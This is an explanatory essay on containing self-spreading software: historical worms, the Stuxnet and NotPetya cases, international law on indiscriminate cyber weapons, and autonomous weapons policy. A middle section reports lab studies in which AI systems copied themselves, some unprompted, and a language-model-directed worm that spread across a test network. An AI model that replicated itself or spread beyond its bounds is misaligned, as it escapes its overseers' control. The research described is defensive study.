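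Speed matters most when containment depends on people noticing the problem. The PARC worm had done its damage before anyone arrived in the morning, but a stop signal still ended the episode at once. To protect most machines from Slammer, someone would have had to recognize the problem and send a stop signal within a minute or two. For anything that fast, the limit has to be in place beforehand or work automatically, which is why Moore and colleagues called for automatic defenses.

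How well a stop mechanism works depends on the conditions when somebody has to use it. The PARC signal reached every copy because the local network was still working, and the program responded to it. Morris's warning failed because the network it depended on was not working. WannaCry's check could stop new infections but could not restore a hospital's encrypted files.

Ownership of the machines seems to have made the largest difference, because it affected all the other remedies. The Xerox worm was the only one of the five that its author could stop, and the only one that stayed on machines belonging to the author's employer. Xerox could set rules for its worms, watch them, and send people to restart the crashed machines. With the later worms, each owner had to learn of the problem and fix it separately. Patches for Slammer and WannaCry were available months before the outbreaks, but many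 owners had not installed them. Five famous cases can't establish a general law, and worms that someone quietly contained are less likely to have become famous.

### Are "good" viruses a bad idea?

Vesselin Bontchev, an antivirus researcher at the University of Hamburg, had set out the case against programs like Welchia nine years before it appeared. Bontchev, in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, a 1994 conference paper, collected objections from members of an online forum on viruses. He used "virus" broadly, to include worms. There were twelve objections:

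1. *Control.* The author cannot determine where the program goes. It may reach systems on which nobody tested it, including some that did not exist when the author wrote it.
2. *Recognition.* Antivirus software cannot reliably tell good viruses from bad ones, and a false alarm can cost as much as an infection.
3. *Wasted resources.* Every copy takes up memory, disk space and computing time.
4. *Bug containment.* An author who finds a mistake has no good way to withdraw or replace the copies already in circulation.
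5. *Compatibility.* Some programs refuse to run if anything has modified them. Asking the user's permission first can be dangerous too, for example on a hospital computer that has to act immediately.
6. *Effectiveness.* An ordinary program could do the same job without the risks of self-copying.
7. *Unauthorized changes.* Altering someone's data without permission is unethical and in many countries illegal.
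8. *Copyright and ownership.* Changes can void the owner's right to technical support. A lawyer with impaired sight lost support for his screen software until he had removed a fairly harmless virus.
9. *Misuse.* Someone else can modify a good virus to carry malicious code.
10. *Responsibility.* The idea gives irresponsible virus writers an excuse to call their work research.
11. *Trust.* Users stop believing that they control their own machines.
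12. *Bad reputation.* People will reject anything called a virus, whatever it does.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. Bontchev regarded the last two as misunderstandings to work around, and he conceded that an author could test a virus on a fairly large number of systems. Only the control and bug-containment objections concern containability, and the bug-containment objection is especially hard to answer. All software has bugs, but the company behind an ordinary program usually knows how to get a fix to its customers.

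Bontchev then applied the list to viruses written with supposedly good aims. A virus that hunted other viruses, much as Welchia later did, failed ten of the twelve tests. Another encrypted a user's disks to keep them private. He found that it was practical only with its ability to spread switched off, which made it an ordinary encryption program. This is good evidence for the effectiveness objection.

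The best-known defender of beneficial viruses was Fred Cohen, who had produced the first formal definition of a computer virus. He offered $1,000 for the first clearly useful one, and according to *Are There Good Viruses?*, no one had yet won it. Cohen proposed a program that would copy itself around a network and delete temporary files, but only on machines where an administrator had placed an invitation. Removing the invitations would shut it down. Bontchev thought this dealt with much of the control problem, but objected that the program did not verify who had sent it and that each computer could delete its own temporary files more easily.

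His own answer to the twelve objections extended Cohen's idea and is probably the best one. A self-copying program would spread only to computers whose administrators had sent it a signed invitation. It would prove its identity on arrival, and signed messages could later update or terminate it. It would leave other programs alone. His example was a company network that checks each computer as it logs in and offers to install the latest antivirus software. Users who refuse cannot use the network. Nearly two decades later, WeLiveSecurity's *The Good Virus* (2011) described this as "pretty much how we do it now".

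Bontchev's reply succeeds because his example lacks most of the features that define a worm. He admitted that few people would call it a virus, and he thought much of the dispute came from the two sides using different definitions. Schneier argued that good software distribution lets people choose what to install, stop an installation partway, remove the software and see where it has gone, and that each of these makes a program worse at spreading by itself. He concluded that viral spreading is inherently bad whatever the payload. Bontchev's example suggests, more narrowly, that self-copying is acceptable if each machine's owner has agreed to it and someone can still correct or stop it. Welchia spread without the owners' permission, and its author had no way to correct it. A better patch would not have fixed either problem.

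Bontchev also listed the PARC worm among his good examples, but he wrote that the crashes had forced the researchers to end their experiments. Shoch and Hupp contradict this, describing worms that ran for weeks after the crashes. These later worms had a stop signal and a single owner, so they came close to meeting the conditions Bontchev wrote down a decade later.

### Self-copying models and AI-driven worms

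Older worms could do only what their programmers had written into them. In recent laboratory work, researchers have studied whether AI models can copy themselves and whether a model can direct a worm that adapts to the machines it finds.

In 2025 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could copy themselves when told to. A system passed if a separate, working copy of the model was running at the end. One of the 11 was small enough to run on a personal computer. The researchers also described cases in which a system copied itself without being explicitly told to.

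The headline result shows less than the word "self-replication" suggests. The systems had access to their own files and software for acting on the computer, and copying files and starting a program are routine tasks for a capable agent. Making a second copy in a test environment is much easier than getting into someone else's defended computer and staying there. The result still matters for stopping an agent, because switching off one copy is not enough if another is running elsewhere.

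For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), a Toronto-linked team built a worm directed by a language model and released it on an isolated network of 33 computers and other devices. The team ran fifteen seven-day experiments. On average, the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 of the 33 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or about 62%, according to a summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. The worm also exploited three vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training data ended.

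The team had made the network vulnerable on purpose, so 62% is not an estimate of how the worm would do against a well-maintained one. They did not try to make the worm hard to detect or as harmful as possible. They built in containment measures and left operational details out of the paper. The experiments showed that such a worm is feasible, which was the team's stated purpose.

The headline of Page's (2026) *Live Science* report on the study quoted the phrase "You can't patch your way out of it", but the report noted that not all experts saw cause for panic. The headline is right that no single patch would stop a worm that can look for a different weakness on each machine, whereas one patch closed the hole that Slammer used. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that patching still blocks some of the worm's routes, as do dividing a network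 into separate parts, isolating infected machines and canceling stolen credentials. All of these measures depend on each network's owner, as they did in 1988.

The AI-driven worm has to work out what to do on each machine and is currently slower than traditional worms, so people would have more time to respond than the few minutes they had with Slammer. The researchers expect that advantage to shrink as models improve and become cheaper to run. Even a slow worm may be difficult to stop at its source, because once it has spread widely enough, it could keep operating after its creator's own equipment is gone.

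The researchers took precautions that kept the worm inside the laboratory in every experiment. They still call for common standards for such research, and warn that as models become more capable, researchers will need more layers of protection to keep prototypes from escaping, by accident or on purpose.

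## Can software that spreads be made to harm only its target?

Designers of self-spreading software can restrict where its payload runs even if they can't fully control where the software spreads. Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged an Iranian uranium plant around 2009, reached more than 100,000 computers but, as far as analysts could tell, damaged equipment only at the plant. NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017, destroyed data wherever it ran.

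### Stuxnet and NotPetya

The Stuxnet worm targeted the enrichment plant at Natanz, where its payload made centrifuges run at damaging speeds. The payload activated only if it found the particular industrial set-up used there.

The evidence of damage at Natanz is indirect. According to the Iran Times, international inspectors found in late 2009 that the plant had stopped using 1,000 centrifuges, which made it probable that Stuxnet had disabled a major part of the complex.

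More is known about the spread, because the worm recorded details of each machine it infected. *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (MCPmag, 2011) reports that the security company Symantec had counted more than 100,000 infected computers by the end of September 2010, more than 60,000 of them in Iran. Symantec traced 12,000 of the infections to five organizations in Iran, and *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* (Schwartz, 2011) reports that these had started from ten computers. Another security company, ESET, also found the infections concentrated in Iran, based on its own detection data. Its figures were published in SecurityWeek, and it described Stuxnet's worldwide total as tiny compared with those of common worms of the time.

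About four in ten of the infected computers were outside Iran. *Limiting Viral Spread* (Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano, 2021), a paper from Leiden University, explains how this happened. The attackers put an early version directly into the plant's network, but they sent a later one through five outside contractors, and it spread to the contractors' other customers. The oil company Chevron was also infected, but its systems were not damaged.

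NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its encryption was irreversible, so paying could not bring the data back. It entered through accounting software that all kinds of organizations used in Ukraine, including multinational companies, and ran its payload without checking what sort of machine it was on. The shipping company Maersk, one of many victims, reported losing 49,000 laptops and 3,500 servers, about half as many machines as Stuxnet infected worldwide. Kaminska and colleagues write that most of the damage occurred outside Ukraine.

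### Containing spread and containing harm

A designer can fail to contain a program's spread and still contain its harm. Stuxnet reached Chevron's network and did no damage there, but Maersk lost tens of thousands of computers to NotPetya.

Restricting a worm's payload to its target contains the harm only if the spreading itself is harmless. The Slammer worm did its damage solely through the traffic it generated as it spread. A worm that runs its payload only after confirming it has reached its target could still clog any network it crosses.

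Stuxnet's attackers limited its harm in advance, but they left copies on machines outside the target, although Kaminska and colleagues note that they could probably have deleted them. The attackers may have had more than one motive for limiting the harm. Richard Clarke, a former US counterterrorism chief, said the worm felt as if "a team of Washington lawyers" had written or governed it. Bellovin, Landau and Lin (2017) give a more practical reason. One round of broken centrifuges would not have set Iran back much, so the attackers needed the worm to stay hidden and keep working, and damage elsewhere would have led people to investigate. An attacker who doesn't need secrecy has less reason to avoid such damage.

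### The Tallinn Manual's rule

International lawyers have mostly concluded that harm is what matters. The main text is the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013), which a group of legal and technical experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia, the CCDCOE. The manual does not bind states. Its Rule 43 bans means or methods of cyber warfare that are indiscriminate by nature. The rule has the same two tests as Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, one for aim and one for effects. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* replaced the first edition and renumbered this rule as Rule 105.

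The first edition's commentary gives an example of a weapon that passes the aiming test but fails the effects test. In the example, a state's malware can target a particular military network, but once inside, it will inevitably spread into civilian networks and do harm there that the attacker cannot control.

Uncontrolled spread breaks the rule only if the harm is serious enough to count as collateral damage. The commentary calls the uncontrollable spread of harmless or merely inconvenient or annoying effects "irrelevant" to a weapon's legality. By its account, "Stuxnet-like malware" that spreads widely through civilian systems but damages only specific enemy equipment does not break the rule. Nor does an unforeseeable malfunction, as long as the state properly reviewed the weapon before fielding it.

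The experts "struggled to identify" any cyber weapon that would violate the rule. Even a program that can't tell one target from another could lawfully be used in a closed military network, where it would be unlikely to reach civilians. This is a narrow reading of "indiscriminate by nature," because a weapon passes if it has even one lawful use. NotPetya might pass under this reading, since someone could have released it inside a sealed network. The objection would be to releasing it through software that civilian firms relied on, and the manual covers such a release under a separate rule on indiscriminate attacks.

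In *Methods and Means of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Boothby, a retired British air commodore who served on the manual's editorial committee, states the test in a way that is easier to apply. He asks whether a cyber weapon both engages its intended target and "reasonably limits its damaging effect" to it. He also distinguishes first-order effects on data in the target computer, second-order effects on the service that computer provides, and third-order effects on the people who depend on the service. Malware can therefore stay on the right computer and still be indiscriminate, if disabling that computer would injure civilians who rely on it.

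### A restriction that might fail

Stuxnet's restriction worked, but designers can't always count on that. NATO CCDCOE's *Scenario 28*, a hypothetical case in the online Cyber Law Toolkit, describes a restriction that its designers think may fail.

State A is at war with State B and wants to destroy consoles in B's military command system. Its operators write self-spreading malware with a restriction meant to keep it from activating on civilian consoles, which they know run the same software. They still see a moderate likelihood that it will spread and ruin one civilian console at a university in B and many at universities in neutral State C. They also expect significant financial losses and minor disruption from lost connections, but State A launches the malware anyway.

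The first step is to decide whether the operation is an "attack," since many of the rules protecting civilians apply only to attacks. States disagree about what damage makes an operation an attack. A later version of NATO CCDCOE's *Scenario 28* lists Denmark, Israel and Peru among those that count only physical damage, while France, Germany, Japan and others also count disabling a system. The ICRC takes the wider view. Here the consoles would have to be replaced, so the scenario follows the majority of the Tallinn experts and treats the operation as an attack. The command system is clearly a military target.

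The next step is to add up the expected civilian harm, which in B is one console. Financial loss and disruption are not damage to civilian objects, and some lawyers would leave them out altogether. In the scenario, as in the ICRC's view, both affect how much weight the ruined consoles should get.

Lawyers also disagree about the consoles in C. Some count only harm in the countries at war, partly to avoid extending to neutral countries a rule that tolerates some civilian harm. Others count all foreseeable harm, wherever it happens. The scenario applies the second approach as the better supported one. Even so, it concludes that the damage would probably not be excessive, because the command system is critical to B's ability to fight. A full answer would depend on the circumstances and on what a reasonable commander would decide.

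The operation would probably still be unlawful under the law of neutrality, which protects countries that are not at war, because the harm in C was foreseeable and more than trivial. Proportionality allows the operation by weighing the universities' losses against a military gain, a trade that C has no reason to accept.

The analysis counts every console the malware might ruin and does not discuss whether to reduce that count for the chance that the restriction holds. Suppose the restriction has a 40% chance of failing and 500 consoles are exposed. The expected loss is 0.4 × 500 = 200 consoles. But every copy of the malware has the same restriction, so a flaw that defeats it on one console could defeat it on most of them. The actual loss may therefore be close to either zero or 500, and a commander who plans for 200 would be planning for an unlikely outcome.

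### What limiting the harm requires

Bellovin, Landau and Lin argue that not all cyber weapons are indiscriminate. To use one discriminately, they say, an attacker must be able to direct it at designated targets, and it must cause as little significant harm as possible to anything else. They add that the way a weapon spreads must not itself cause major disruption. They judge that Stuxnet would easily meet this requirement but the Morris worm would not.

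Both conditions depend on detailed knowledge of the target, usually much more than an attacker needs for a conventional strike. It can be hard to see from outside, for example, that a foreign ministry's mail server also serves the health ministry, and that disabling it would cut off both. Damaging a computer can do more harm than destroying it, because connected systems may be programmed to cope with a lost connection but not to recognize corrupted data. Perkovich and Levite (2017) are more cautious about all such planning, because the effects of cyber weapons may be difficult to predict with confidence.

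Stuxnet is good evidence that someone can build a worm whose harm is contained, but weak evidence that many people can. Its makers knew the plant's equipment in detail and revised the worm several times. Buchanan (2017), in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*, calls Stuxnet "probably the exception" in preventing collateral damage and warns against generalizing from it.

### Reviewing the design before release

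A soldier chooses where to point a rifle each time he fires it, so lawyers can review the rifle once and judge each use separately. Kaminska and colleagues argue that this division makes no sense for automated malware, because its design determines which machines it enters after release and what it does to them. They conclude that states should review each operation before launching it.

One proposal is a non-binding norm under which states would design cyber operations so as not to inflict damage indiscriminately. Its rationale is that operations like NotPetya fall below the level of force at which international humanitarian law applies. Britain condemned NotPetya's "indiscriminate design" and the United States called it reckless, but neither formally said it broke international law. The proposed norm is stricter than the *Tallinn Manual* because it counts destroyed data as damage, even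 without physical harm, and treats indiscriminate spread caused by coding errors or unforeseen interactions as a breach.

Some governments share this worry. In a UN working group on cyber security, the Netherlands said cyber operations that run independently are "once launched, outside the control of the initiators", so nobody can ensure that they comply with the law. The group's final report in 2021 left out the concern about automation because states had not reached consensus on it.

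The Stuxnet case supports only part of the argument that design determines use. The restriction on the worm's payload was a design choice, and it worked wherever the worm spread. But the worm escaped from Natanz because the attackers changed how they delivered it. Kaminska and colleagues treat delivery as part of the design. This keeps their claim consistent but broadens "design" to include the decision about where to release the program.

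Boothby says early review is difficult in practice because a cyber weapon under development may be so generic that a lawyer can only speculate about its effects, which depend on what the target is connected to and who relies on it. He still recommends reviewing every cyber weapon during development, then advising the commander again once the target is known. NATO CCDCOE's *Scenario 22* adds that operators often tailor these tools to a single mission and may have to adjust them in real time, and suggests placing a legal adviser close to the operation. Kaminska and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a full legal review after every edit would be impractical.

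All of these positions put the main decision before launch, but they differ on how much a reviewer can learn from the code without knowing the target. Boothby seems right that the code alone is not enough. A reviewer can tell from the code whether the payload checks where it is before acting, but not whether a health ministry depends on the targeted server.

Outsiders can also examine the code after an attack, as analysts did with both worms, and see whether its designers tried to limit the damage. This gives governments a basis for criticizing the attacker, though it comes too late to help the victims.

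### What harmless spread still costs

The owners of infected machines have to clean them even if the spread was harmless, though the *Tallinn Manual* treats such spread as irrelevant. Bellovin, Landau and Lin point out that the usual advice after an intrusion is to wipe the machine and reinstall everything, whether or not the intruder damaged any files. If that took two hours per computer, cleaning 100,000 of them would take 200,000 hours, or about a hundred years of one person's full-time work.

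Owners also can't know at first that an infection is harmless. In February 2011, after months of analysis, Symantec's technical report *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) still described the target only as an industrial control system "likely in Iran, such as a gas pipeline or power plant". A company that had found the worm in its control systems the previous summer had good reason to worry.

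A defender of the manual could reply that the law of war has to compare such disruption with the alternatives. A day of reinstalling software is minor compared with a bombing raid on the same plant, and a rule that treated every nuisance to civilians as unlawful damage would prohibit almost any military operation. This defense of the threshold is fair in wartime but much weaker in peacetime, when the owner of an infected computer has no part in any conflict and there may be no bombing raid to avoid.

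Software that spreads without harming other computers might still damage trust in the internet. Rovner and the computer scientist Tyler Moore studied what followed Stuxnet and Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance, and Rovner (2017) reports the results in *Are Cyber Weapons Too Dangerous to Use?*. People kept going online in record numbers, companies stayed online and spent more on defense, and most states kept cooperating with the United States on cyber security, including India, where Stuxnet had spread. Attacks did not become more frequent or severe. Rovner concludes that fear of lasting collateral damage need not deter officials, though he calls the data immature and incomplete.

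Buchanan replies that online shopping is poor evidence of what governments fear or how they respond. China cited US spying when it withdrew from joint talks on cyber security, and other countries began requiring companies to keep data within their borders. He also doubts that anyone can reliably tell which secret operation provoked which response. These examples mostly concern Snowden's disclosures, so they don't show that Stuxnet's spread itself did much damage to trust. Rovner's evidence doesn't show that the damage was small either, because it combines the effects of a worm with those of a surveillance scandal.

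Reuse is a more lasting concern, because a worm, unlike a bomb, leaves copies that other people can study. Bellovin, Landau and Lin mention later malware for industrial systems that borrowed some of Stuxnet's methods and clearly came from a different group. They suggest that attackers make their code harder to reuse and eventually disclose the weaknesses it relied on, so that potential victims can fix them. *A review of Bellovin/Landau/Lin's paper on Cyber Weapons* (2016), a blog post about an earlier draft, objects that historical evidence does not support their conclusions on proliferation, and that they confusingly use "cyber weapons" for both spying and sabotage tools.

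NotPetya reportedly used tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. If so, the best-known case of reuse came from a theft, and containing the spread of a released worm would not have prevented it. Anyone who adapts the code, wherever they got it, can leave out a restriction on the payload, so the restriction protects bystanders only from the original version.

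## How is the rule applied to autonomous weapons and autonomous cyber agents?

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system (AWS) selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. The person who activates it does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where, and so has to judge the effects of the weapon before it selects a target. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper published in October 2025 and updated that December, examines what this means for the tests of aim and effects.

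Autonomous weapons need not be new or use AI. The ICRC counts landmines as simple autonomous weapons, along with the automatic guns that protect warships from missiles. A typical system compares its sensor readings with a "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle, and fires when they match. Armed forces have mostly used these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with an operator who can step in. The ICRC worries that armed forces are loosening these limits as they develop swarms and weapons that circle an area looking for targets.

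### From reliability to control

The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature unless its users can comply with the law in all normal or expected circumstances of use.

Whether an autonomous weapon satisfies the rule depends on its reliability, accuracy and predictability. The target profile must describe military objectives, the sensors must detect the right features, the software must trigger only on a match, and the munition must hit what the software selected. A weapon with excellent sensors, software and aim can still kill civilians if the profile is wrong. For example, if the profile describes a utility truck that soldiers have taken over, the weapon may hit a similar truck carrying a fleeing family.

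Some systems are so opaque that their users cannot understand, predict or explain what they will do. The ICRC says using one is "tantamount to blind firing", because the user cannot direct it at a specific objective or control its effects. It is even more worried about machine learning that lets a weapon's functioning change after an attack has begun, since the weapon may then use force in ways nobody foresaw. A swarm may also behave in ways that none of its members would alone. A commander could describe such behavior only as a range of probabilities, and the ICRC doubts that this is enough to direct the weapon or limit its effects. It concludes that these systems would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

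States accept some risk of failure in other weapons. The 1996 rules on landmines allow a small failure rate, and the ICRC asks only that users predict effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty". But a failure rate measured in tests is informative only for similar conditions, and in battle a swarm would also face an enemy trying to deceive it. The ICRC's argument is stronger as a claim that nobody knows a swarm's failure rate in battle.

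The paper is less careful about machine learning. It objects in one place to systems that keep changing during an attack, but elsewhere lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely to be unpredictable. Many systems learn only during development and then stay fixed. They may be opaque, but engineers can at least test the version soldiers will use.

### Judging every possible strike at activation

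Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon system begins, and about whether several strikes make up one attack or many. The ICRC treats each time the weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. The law requires humans to judge whether an attack is lawful, and activation is the last decision a human makes.

The user must therefore make sure that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. The user must also allow for foreseeable changes. Activating a weapon against troop carriers would be indiscriminate if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. So would activating it without knowing what else could trigger it.

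The ICRC thinks nobody can make this assessment without strict limits on how the weapon operates. A weapon active over 4 square kilometers for half an hour covers 2 square-kilometer-hours. The same weapon active over 400 square kilometers for a day covers 9,600, or 4,800 times as much. The danger to civilians would not grow in exact proportion, but a commander could plausibly keep watch over the smaller area but not the larger one.

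The duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful also affects the choice of weapon. According to the ICRC, a timer that deactivates a weapon does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. If an autonomous weapon strikes too fast for anyone to intervene, and using a slower weapon is feasible and would spare civilians, the law may require the slower one.

### The proposed limits

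The ICRC wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. Each of its proposals would mainly either make the weapon hit the right targets or contain its effects.

| Proposed rule | Accuracy or containability |
|---|---|
| Ban systems whose functioning and effects users cannot understand, predict and explain | Both |
| Ban systems that target people | Mainly accuracy. A sensor may not recognize a surrender or a wound |
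| Allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars | Accuracy. A tank stays a military target, while a requisitioned bus may go back to carrying civilians |
| Limit duration and area | Containability, by bounding |
| Limit the number of strikes | Containability, by bounding |
| Use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | Mainly containability. An error then has less to harm |
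| Let a human supervise, intervene and deactivate, as far as feasible | Containability, by stopping |
| Otherwise, require self-destruction or self-neutralization | Containability, by stopping automatically |

None of the rules covers reversal, presumably because nobody can reverse a lethal strike. All the containment has to come from bounding and stopping.

Requirements to contain a weapon's effects are more than a century old. A 1907 Hague convention on naval mines prohibited unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the user's control. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose. These rules did not require mines to distinguish warships from merchant ships. The 2008 convention on cluster munitions addresses both targeting and containment. It exempts weapons from its ban if, among other things, they carry fewer than ten submunitions,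 each of which can detect and engage a single target and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features.

The ICRC partly merges accuracy and containability. It treats unpredictability as a single defect that makes a weapon fail both tests, and it justifies limits on time and area partly by the risk that a target's status will change before the strike. This makes sense for a weapon that carries ordinary explosives, because each blast has a limited radius. The user can lose control only of the number and location of the strikes, and a strike in the wrong place is also a failure of accuracy.

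An autonomous weapon can identify targets accurately and still have effects that nobody can contain. If a weapon recognizes enemy tanks perfectly but nobody can switch it off, it will keep destroying them even if the two sides agree to a ceasefire an hour after launch. Better target recognition would not prevent this. The ICRC's proposals address it through deactivation and self-destruction.

### The case that existing law is enough

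Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, argued in *Out of the Loop* (2013) against a ban on autonomous weapons that Human Rights Watch had proposed the year before. They accepted that existing law would already prohibit some conceivable autonomous weapons outright, but thought that others would be unlawful only if used unlawfully. In their view, supporters of a ban underestimated how far existing law would constrain these weapons. They also pointed out that people are always involved, since somebody has to set the weapon's parameters and decide to use it in a particular place.

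They added that a ban was premature because no fully autonomous weapon had moved beyond the design stage. That claim is out of date, and it depended on a narrow definition that put automatic ship defenses in a separate category. The ICRC counts these defenses as autonomous weapons and describes such weapons as part of contemporary conflict.

Their argument about civilians has held up better. They wrote that banning the technology based on guesses about its future form could mean giving up weapons that would harm fewer civilians than existing ones do. If an autonomous weapon identifies targets better than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier, a ban would lead to more deaths. This is a strong reply to the claim that machines will always aim badly, but it barely addresses whether anyone can stop them.

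Schmitt and Thurnher expect more autonomy in weapons because an enemy can jam the link between a remote-controlled aircraft and its operator, and because future combat may move too fast for human operators to keep up. The same conditions make an autonomous weapon harder to stop. A jammed link also blocks an order to stop, and an operator who is too slow to choose targets is probably too slow to veto them. A force that needs autonomy for these reasons therefore has to rely more on limits set before launch.

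### Time, area and termination in US policy

The US Department of Defense sets such limits in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised version requires testing to show that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Operators must also have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system.

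The directive's stated purpose is to minimize both the probability and the consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. It therefore calls for both accuracy, which lowers the probability, and containability, which limits the consequences. However, it sets no maximum time or area. A weapon could search a whole province for a week and still satisfy the rule, as long as the commander intended this and the weapon stayed within those limits. The ICRC's limits would prohibit this use if there were civilians in the province.

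The rule also depends on the weapon detecting that it has reached a limit. It can track time with a simple clock that is hard to tamper with, but its location is less certain because an enemy can interfere with satellite navigation. A weapon that has miscalculated its position may continue outside its area without detecting that it has left.

### The UN text on effects

Since 2023, a group of government experts has had a mandate to draft elements of an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also contains the 1996 landmine rules. It decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

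*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft by the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, would have barred the use of weapons whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It also asked states to ensure that the people responsible could adequately anticipate and control the effects. The July 2026 draft kept the prohibition, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which urged states not to weaken it.

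The 1977 treaty rule refers only to limiting effects. The draft adds "anticipated", which makes it harder for an attacker to leave unpredictable harm out of the calculation. The July draft also included demands that the weapons work in a predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable way. The ICRC sees these demands and the prohibition together as a way to implement the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

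Earlier drafts also restricted these weapons to targets that are military by nature. The July draft dropped this restriction and did not ban weapons that target people, and the ICRC said both omissions significantly undermined the text. The rule on effects stayed in the draft when this major limit on targets was removed, but that is weak evidence that states care more about containability. The rule on effects refers to existing law, so states could accept it without agreeing to anything new, whereas a limit on targets would have added an obligation.

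Some governments opposed any new obligation. At the group's final session, Türkiye said that references to control and human judgment in the text set no legal standards beyond existing IHL and did not require constant human control, according to a United Nations transcript. Türkiye also said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

On September 3 the group's Dutch chair presented a revised draft. In the United Nations' transcript of the session, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he goes through the main changes, and the prohibition on uncontrollable effects is not among them. Delegations were due to keep negotiating other paragraphs that night, so the wording they adopted by consensus the next day may differ from either draft. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026)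 that the adopted report understated the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. By then more than 70 states supported using the group's work for that purpose, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The convention's Review Conference made the decision in Geneva in November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a majority began the week in favor of negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia and the United States pushed for weaker language, and in the early hours of November 21 Russia was still reportedly objecting to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". States removed both and agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*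 (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that the expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should bind states.

The 1977 rule still applies to autonomous weapons, as it does to all others. States have not agreed on how well a user must be able to predict a weapon's effects, or on how long and how widely it may operate.

### Software agents in cyber operations

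Software agents that carry out cyber operations fall mostly outside both efforts, because the UN talks are about lethal weapons and Directive 3000.09 expressly excludes cyberspace capabilities. Lawyers therefore have to apply the general rules to what they call "autonomous cyber capabilities", meaning software that acts in networks without real-time human control. Rain Liivoja and Ann Väljataga edited a collection of essays, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), for NATO's cyber defense center.

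The ICRC's assessment at activation is harder to apply to a network than to a physical area. An operator would have to consider every machine the agent might reach and everyone who depends on those machines. In the Cyber Law Toolkit's hypothetical case of malware aimed at military consoles, the operators knew which civilian consoles ran the same software, but an agent that chooses its own route through a network may reach machines its operators had not identified.

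Some of the ICRC's limits on autonomous weapons are easy to apply to cyber agents. A limit on duration becomes an expiry date, and a limit on scale becomes a maximum number of machines. Supervision is harder, because an agent sent into an isolated network may have no connection to its operators.

The ICRC worries about weapons that change after activation, and an agent directed by a language model raises a similar concern. The model may stay fixed, but the agent's behavior depends on what it finds and the plans it makes along the way. A lawyer could read Stuxnet's code and see that its payload checked for a particular industrial set-up. If an agent's only restriction is an instruction to avoid civilian systems, the lawyer has to predict how the agent will interpret that instruction on machines nobody has described. The ICRC says states must review a weapon again if its functioning changes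 in a way that affects how it selects or engages targets. Nobody could repeat a legal review each time an agent revised its plan, so a reviewer would have to concentrate on limits the agent cannot change.

The duty to cancel an unlawful attack applies to cyber operations too. The *Tallinn Manual* notes that malicious code that lies dormant until a set moment may leave many opportunities to cancel, while an attack that lasts seconds may leave almost none.

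The American law professor Peter Margulies deals with this problem in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* (2020). He writes about states that use autonomous agents to respond to a cyberattack, where a human may be too slow. In his view these agents have serious flaws, including bias and poor judgment of context, which make it hard for them to keep a response proportionate. But he opposes a broad ban, because it would give the advantage to whoever broke the law first. He asks states to take four precautions instead:

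- *Reconnaissance.* Map the adversary's network before any attack comes, so that the agent does not meet it for the first time during a crisis.
- *Coordination.* Use several systems together, with at least one watching the main agent.
- *Repair.* Help other countries fix networks that the response has affected, for example by supplying patches.
- *Review.* Check the agent's performance regularly and modify it where necessary.

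The mapping and the system that monitors the agent both have to be in place before release. Mapping helps with both accuracy and bounding, since it shows which machines belong to the adversary and what else is connected to them. But the map can go out of date, and an attacker may work through computers that belong to someone else, such as a hospital.

A second system monitoring the agent could intervene faster than a person. It seems the most promising of the four ways to stop an agent, provided that the two systems don't fail in the same way. If both rely on the same mistaken map, the monitor will approve the agent's mistakes.

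Repair comes after the harm and is closer to compensation than to containment. It also depends on the owners of the affected machines installing patches, which many had not done before Slammer and WannaCry.

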